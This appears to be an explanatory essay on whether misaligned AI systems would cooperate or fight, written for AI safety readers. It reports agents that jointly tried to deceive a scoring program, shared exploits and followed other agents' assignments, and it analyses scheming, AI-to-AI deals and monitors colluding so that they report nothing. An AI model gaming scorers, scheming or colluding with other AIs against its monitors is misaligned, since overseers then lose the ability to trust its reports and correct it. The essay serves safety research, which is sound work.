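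| **Learning about the scoring program or reaching it** | 97 |
| **Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
| **Gaining access to shared resources** | 66 |
| **Exploring whatever turned up** | 44 |
| **Following another agent's assignment or dividing up the work** | 25 |
| **Resetting the program they had to attack** | 25 |
| **Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours** | 21 |

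Nearly all of these agents therefore had a reason related to their own task, and about a fifth mentioned the other agents' interests. An agent that cared only about its own score could have joined for most of these reasons, because a general way to deceive the scorer would have helped every agent that needed one.

Other behaviour is harder to explain by self-interest. METR found that agents usually shared discoveries freely, even when sharing had no clear benefit for their own task. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators noticed no agents trying to profit from others' work while contributing nothing. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt and whose results only the other agents could use. Several wrote in their reasoning that this was altruistic.

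These sacrifices may show less concern for others than they seem to, because many volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of a good score. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. The others gain one expected pass in total, so the agent should volunteer if it gives their success a weight above 0.02. An agent with a 30% chance would need a weight above 0.3. One agent with a large budget left hesitated for this reason before concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another abandoned a risky experiment because the likely benefit was too small to justify the risk to its own task.

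Agents with an agent-neutral goal, such as getting as many of these tasks marked as solved as possible, would also have made such sacrifices, without any concern for their peers. Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents may instead have seen the group as a larger self. They may also simply have obeyed, since agents on the message board gave one another assignments, which METR says they may have taken for instructions. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes an important cause was training in which agents carried out work for another agent in charge.

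This kind of obedience doesn't fit either of Perrault and Wilder's two main motives well. An agent that has learned to treat messages from other agents as orders doesn't have to care what those agents want or expect anything in return. It would also be easier to exploit, because anyone who could post a convincing order could direct it.

METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, and its evidence about motives is limited. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT Sol to read them and did not check the classifications in detail. GPT Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, though about 95% of the agents came from an internal research model. The investigators had the agents' full reasoning, whereas Perrault and Wilder had only summaries for GPT Sol, but GLM's results show that even full reasoning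 can leave out a motive.

The most useful missing evidence is how these agents would have treated one another if their interests had conflicted. One agent's success on the test didn't prevent another's, so terminal concern, a shared goal and a habit of obedience would all have encouraged them to help one another. A much better test would have let only one of the same agents pass.

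## Whether misaligned AI systems would combine or fight

Developers who don't fully trust any of their AI systems can still use them to check one another. AIs whose goals differ from people's may also have different goals from each other, so each might have a reason to report the others. The blogger Goedecke quotes one of the OpenAI agents that judged a peer's request by how helping would affect its own task, but those agents' interests hardly conflicted. With more at stake, AIs with their own goals might join forces against people, side with people against other AIs, or fight each other.

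### Deals and similar goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) studies AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Carlsmith calls this *scheming*. In the usual story, the AI schemes to stop training from changing its goal, so that it can pursue that goal once it has escaped human control. Carlsmith also describes ways an AI might work for the success of other AIs without having to pass on its own goal.

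Misaligned AI systems with different goals could combine by making a deal. An early model would help a later one gain power, and the later model would use some of that power to serve the early model's goal. But the later model may not exist yet when the early one has to decide whether to help. By the time the later model could repay the favour, it would already have the power, so it could keep all of it.

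Alternatively, the two models may have similar goals by default, because they have similar architectures and learned from similar data. The early model would then help the later one because they share the same goals, and neither has to promise anything or help in return. Their goals don't have to match exactly. An AI whose goals are closer to other AIs' than to people's may still prefer that AIs end up in control.

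These two alternatives worry Carlsmith most. He thinks similar goals are probably the less speculative one, because deals depend on the AIs' ability to predict or bind each other. He expects a model's values to be much closer to those of its successor, or of another company's model from the same generation, than to any given human's. He allows that differences in training might make AIs' motivations diverge more than people are used to seeing among themselves.

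Similar goals lead to an alliance only if they are agent-neutral. If an AI expects its successors to share such a goal, it has less reason to resist retraining, so developers can't take its compliance as proof that it isn't scheming.

### What superintelligent AIs might arrange

Yudkowsky thinks AIs could achieve much more through deals. In 2022 he argued that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would naturally cooperate with one another and not with people. They could reason about one another's code, or about what that code probably was, and trust partners whose commitments they could verify. An AI assigned to check another's work might approve it in return for half the universe. People couldn't join such agreements because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Soares thinks people couldn't bargain with a paperclip maximiser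 for the same reason.

Yudkowsky also offers a reason for the later model to return the early model's help. Suppose the early model is good at predicting what the later one will do, and helps only if it expects the later one to help in return. A later model that follows a theory like functional decision theory would then return the help, because only models that do so are helped in the first place.

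Carlsmith thinks this assumes too much. To make a commitment that another neural network could verify, a network would have to be able to change its own weights in the right way, and the other would have to understand the result. He finds both assumptions quite strong for AIs only somewhat more capable than people. People would also start with a great deal of power, so uniting against them might not be the AIs' best plan. Much of the disagreement is about which AIs are meant. Yudkowsky is generally describing superintelligences, and he could be right about them even if the first AIs that scheme can't make such deals.

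*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that AIs could form an alliance without any of these abilities. It imagines two industrial nations, old enemies, that both want to colonise a tribe's land. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. The offer is good, but the two nations meet far more often and understand each other much better than either understands the tribe. One nation hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation. Its rival works out the plan and makes a better offer while the tribe is absent. The two nations still hate each other, but they divide the land between them.

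The story that misaligned AIs would combine is persuasive if AIs can talk to each other more easily than people can talk to them. The same reasoning favours people at an earlier stage. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that people can make an AI an offer today, before a later AI exists to make one.

### Why an early AI might side with people

Redwood Research's post is about misaligned AIs that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. More capable models will soon replace them. For such an AI to get much of what it wants, a successor has to gain power and be willing to serve the early AI's goal. The successor might be willing because it shares that goal, because it is repaying a favour, or because the early AI influenced its training. Redwood Research doubts that influencing the training would work, because the developers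 have already failed to give an AI the goal they intended, and the early AI would have to work in secret.

It also doubts that the goals will match. If an AI's goal is agent-relative, a successor with the same kind of goal would not help achieve that goal. Other early AIs may be unsure what they would value after reflection, and Redwood Research thinks this should make them less sure that others would value the same things. If training in effect picks a goal at random from the many compatible with good performance, two AIs are unlikely to get the same one.

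A reader of the Redwood Research post objected that an AI can be unsure of its own values and still expect other misaligned AIs to reach the same values on reflection. The objection is logically correct, but there may be no agreed method for reflecting on values, and Hofstadter's friends disagreed even about a simple question of cooperation.

Another reader asked why anyone should expect a random draw to give two AIs different goals. If there are 1,000 equally likely goals and the draws are independent, the two AIs get the same goal one time in 1,000. But if there is a 30% chance that similar training gives both AIs the same goal, their goals match at least 30% of the time. Developers could reduce this chance by changing major elements of training from one model to the next, as Redwood Research suggests.

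How much people would have to offer an early AI depends on what it expects from its successor. Suppose the successor will take control with probability 0.3 if the early AI does nothing, and 0.1 if it helps people. Let $v$ be the share of the universe's resources that the early AI expects to go to its goal if the successor wins. People offer it a share $x$ for its help, which they can pay only if they stay in control, and it thinks they will keep their word with probability $k$. If its utility is proportional to that share, helping people is better for it when

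$$0.1v + 0.9kx > 0.3v, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x > \frac{0.22\,v}{k}$$

Suppose first that the AI trusts people completely, so $k$ is 1. If it is 90% sure that the successor shares its agent-neutral goal, people have to offer the AI about a fifth of everything. If the successor has a different goal and there is only a 5% chance that it will give the AI half the universe in return, $v$ is 0.025 and an offer of 0.6% is enough. An AI that expects nothing from its successor, because its goal is agent-relative, would accept any offer it believed at all. So besides the reasons Carlsmith gives, similar goals are worrying because people have to offer much more for the AI's help.

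If the AI thinks people are only 50% likely to keep their word, all these offers have to double. Redwood Research considers making credible promises the central difficulty. It proposes that developers pay into a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and that the foundation hold most of the money until people can judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats the problem as easier to solve and suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon.

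### Whether AIs could read one another

AIs that want to make deals with each other also need credible promises. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a LessWrong discussion, begins with a user who doubts that AIs would be especially good at this. The user raises the familiar objection that AIs may have no explicit goals to merge, and suggests that reading another AI's code might be about as useful as looking at another person's MRI scan. An AI could run a copy of its partner to see what it does, but it would have as much trouble containing the copy as people would. Similar training may make AIs resemble one another, but people are even more alike and still fight. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) adds that an AI might deceive others about what code it is running.

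One commenter said that AIs that repeatedly improve themselves will probably end up with explicit goals, because such goals make an AI harder to manipulate and easier to cooperate with. Two AIs without explicit goals could still jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between their own, which the commenter compared to having and raising children together. The commenter thought this would be easier for AIs with simple goals, such as paperclip maximisers.

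If the AIs built a joint successor, each would still have to make sure that it really had the agreed values, which is the problem their own developers failed to solve. Superintelligences might well manage it, but early misaligned AIs would have no obvious advantage over those developers.

Another commenter asked what would happen if companies ran billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann's mind, and the copies decided it would be better if they were in charge. The user who had started the discussion doubted the copies would decide anything as a group, and thought most would probably end up working for the people who created them or worked with them most closely. That is plausible if the copies' goals are agent-relative, but much less so if they all want the same agent-neutral outcome.

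### Many different systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that developers can prevent collusion by choosing the right conditions. A few similar AIs that communicate freely and meet repeatedly can collude fairly easily, especially if their plan still works when some refuse to join. Collusion is much harder among many different AIs that have opposing tasks, limited communication and no way to observe one another's past choices. Drexler thinks developers have good reason to choose such conditions even apart from preventing collusion, because varied critics are better at finding mistakes.

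Suppose five AIs review a plan that involves a deception. Each has a 10% chance of going along with it, and any one of them can expose it. All five will go along once in 100,000 times if their decisions are independent, but once in ten times if they are copies that always respond alike.

Adding more AIs can also increase the risk. If any two out of 20 AIs could do serious harm together, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to, there is a 61% chance that at least two are willing. Drexler's approach therefore needs a design in which a single honest AI can stop the others.

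In reply to an earlier version of the argument, Yudkowsky said that if 20 entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating, it takes a certain hubris to think you can make them defect. Drexler didn't accept this objection, because he was claiming only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and an arrangement that fails to prevent it wouldn't refute that claim. Yudkowsky could accept that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but he asked what people could do with them that would prevent stronger AIs from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler answered that people could use the weaker AIs to design and test defences in advance.

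Another participant argued that a misaligned AI could unite with humanity against a second AI as easily as the two AIs could unite against humanity. Yudkowsky answered that AIs could predict one another well enough to cooperate, but that people couldn't predict them.

Drexler's case is strongest for AIs that only answer questions, because developers can control what information each one receives. The OpenAI agents, nearly all running on one model, were much further from his conditions. They managed to exchange messages, which is a reason not to rely on limited communication alone, but it is weak evidence of how a group of truly different AIs would have behaved.

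### Systems trained as if they were alone

AIs might also fail to cooperate because of how developers train them. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out that developers train models on fixed collections of text, then adjust them with fixed measures of success and test them on fixed benchmarks. Nothing in this process adapts to what the model does. Trivedi and colleagues call the approach *solipsistic*, after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind exists.

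They imagine three AI reservation services in San Francisco that make fake bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though each service has done exactly what its developers asked.

The total effect of pursuing a strategy more aggressively is

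$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{effect of how others respond}$$

Suppose a service gains 3 tables directly from more fake bookings but loses 5 when the restaurants respond. It ends up with 2 fewer tables, although past data showed only the gain.

One objection is that a capable optimiser would learn from this. A paperclip maximiser that keeps losing steel in fights has as much reason to study its neighbours as to study metallurgy. Trivedi and colleagues reply that greater capability can't remove the problem. An AI has no past data on how the world will respond to its own arrival, and others may change their behaviour because they know it is predicting them. They compare this to financial markets, where decades of better models have not produced reliable long-range forecasts.

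This is a good argument against perfect prediction, but cooperation often requires much less. FairBot needs to prove only one fact about its partner, and Anthropic's sellers kept prices high just by matching one another. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that if greater capability were enough, failures to cooperate should become less common as models improve. Failures did become less common in Anthropic's contest over a codebase, though differences in training could account for some of the decline.

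They have a stronger reply to the idea that competition will teach AIs to cooperate. Competition favours cooperation when agents meet repeatedly, can recognise one another and can punish cheats before they do too much damage. But AIs often interact anonymously, and a company can retrain a system or release it under another name. An optimiser that could learn to avoid fights might therefore get into its first serious one before it has learned to avoid them.

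Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids harmful ones. By that definition, AI sellers that collude to raise prices have failed to cooperate. A solipsistic superintelligence could be uncooperative in this sense and still be very good at conspiring with other AIs, so their thesis gives little reason to expect misaligned AIs to stay divided.

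### How the outcome depends on the conditions

Much of the dispute depends on what kind of goals the AIs have, what they can verify about each other, and how much they would lose by fighting. In the ore deposit example, a fight destroyed 40 of the 100 units. If the two machines were equally confident, each would have to put its own chance of winning above 83% before no split could satisfy both. If a fight destroyed only 4 units, the threshold would be 52%. A fight is therefore much easier to start by mistake when it would destroy little.

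The table assumes two AIs of roughly equal strength. "Can verify" means that each AI can check the other's goal and strength, and whether the other has bound itself to a promise.

| Goals | Can verify? | Cost of fighting to the AIs | Expected conduct towards the other AI | Consequence for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared and agent-neutral** | yes | any | They work together without a deal | Neither AI is a reliable check on the other |
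| **Shared and agent-neutral** | no | high | They test each other and cooperate cautiously | Checks may work at first, then fail as trust grows |
| **Shared and agent-neutral** | no | low | Either may attack the other as a possible impostor | People may suffer damage and then face a single AI |
| **Different or agent-relative** | yes | high | They trade or merge their goals | People lose out unless they are part of the deal |
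| **Different or agent-relative** | yes | low | They make a deal, with little room to haggle | The AIs are united against people, as above |
| **Different or agent-relative** | no | high | They keep an uneasy peace that may break down | People can bargain with each side, but a war would be disastrous |
| **Different or agent-relative** | no | low | They fight often or strike first | People suffer the damage and may then face the winner |

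People are in the best position when AIs have different goals, can't verify each other's promises and have a lot to lose by fighting. Each AI then has a reason to consider an offer from people, if it finds people's promises more credible than those of other AIs. This advantage may not last, because the AIs would gain from learning to verify each other's promises.

### Why people could lose either way

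When AIs combine, people lose a safeguard they may still be relying on. If two monitors each miss one harmful act in ten, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only one in 100. If both collude with the AI they are monitoring, they report nothing. The developers might take the lack of reports as evidence of safety and give all three systems more power.

Conflict between AIs doesn't necessarily protect people. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the Spanish conquistadors fought one another while conquering the Americas. Rival AIs could likewise take control of people's land, factories and power stations without agreeing on how to divide them.

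They could also destroy what people depend on, such as farmland, hospitals and the electricity supply. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, notes that a conflict can do serious harm to people without doing serious harm to the AIs involved. Two paperclip maximisers with agent-relative goals might care about damage to their factories but have no reason to spare a city's water supply. They would prefer peace only to avoid their own losses, which could be small even if millions of people died.

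Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that aligning each AI system would not sufficiently reduce the risk of a catastrophic breakdown in bargaining between them. Two AIs could faithfully serve two countries and still fight because neither could prove its strength or trust the other's promises. Torges also argues that people can't safely leave this problem for the AIs to solve, and that developers are better placed to coordinate on it than the more far-sighted systems that will succeed them.

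Some measures against collusion between AIs make conflict between them more likely, and vice versa. Training AIs in very different ways makes them less likely to share a goal and collude, but it also gives them more reasons to fight. Helping AIs verify one another's promises could prevent a war between them, but it could also help them unite against people. Tools that let people verify an AI's promises are more clearly useful, because people could then join agreements that AIs might otherwise make without them.
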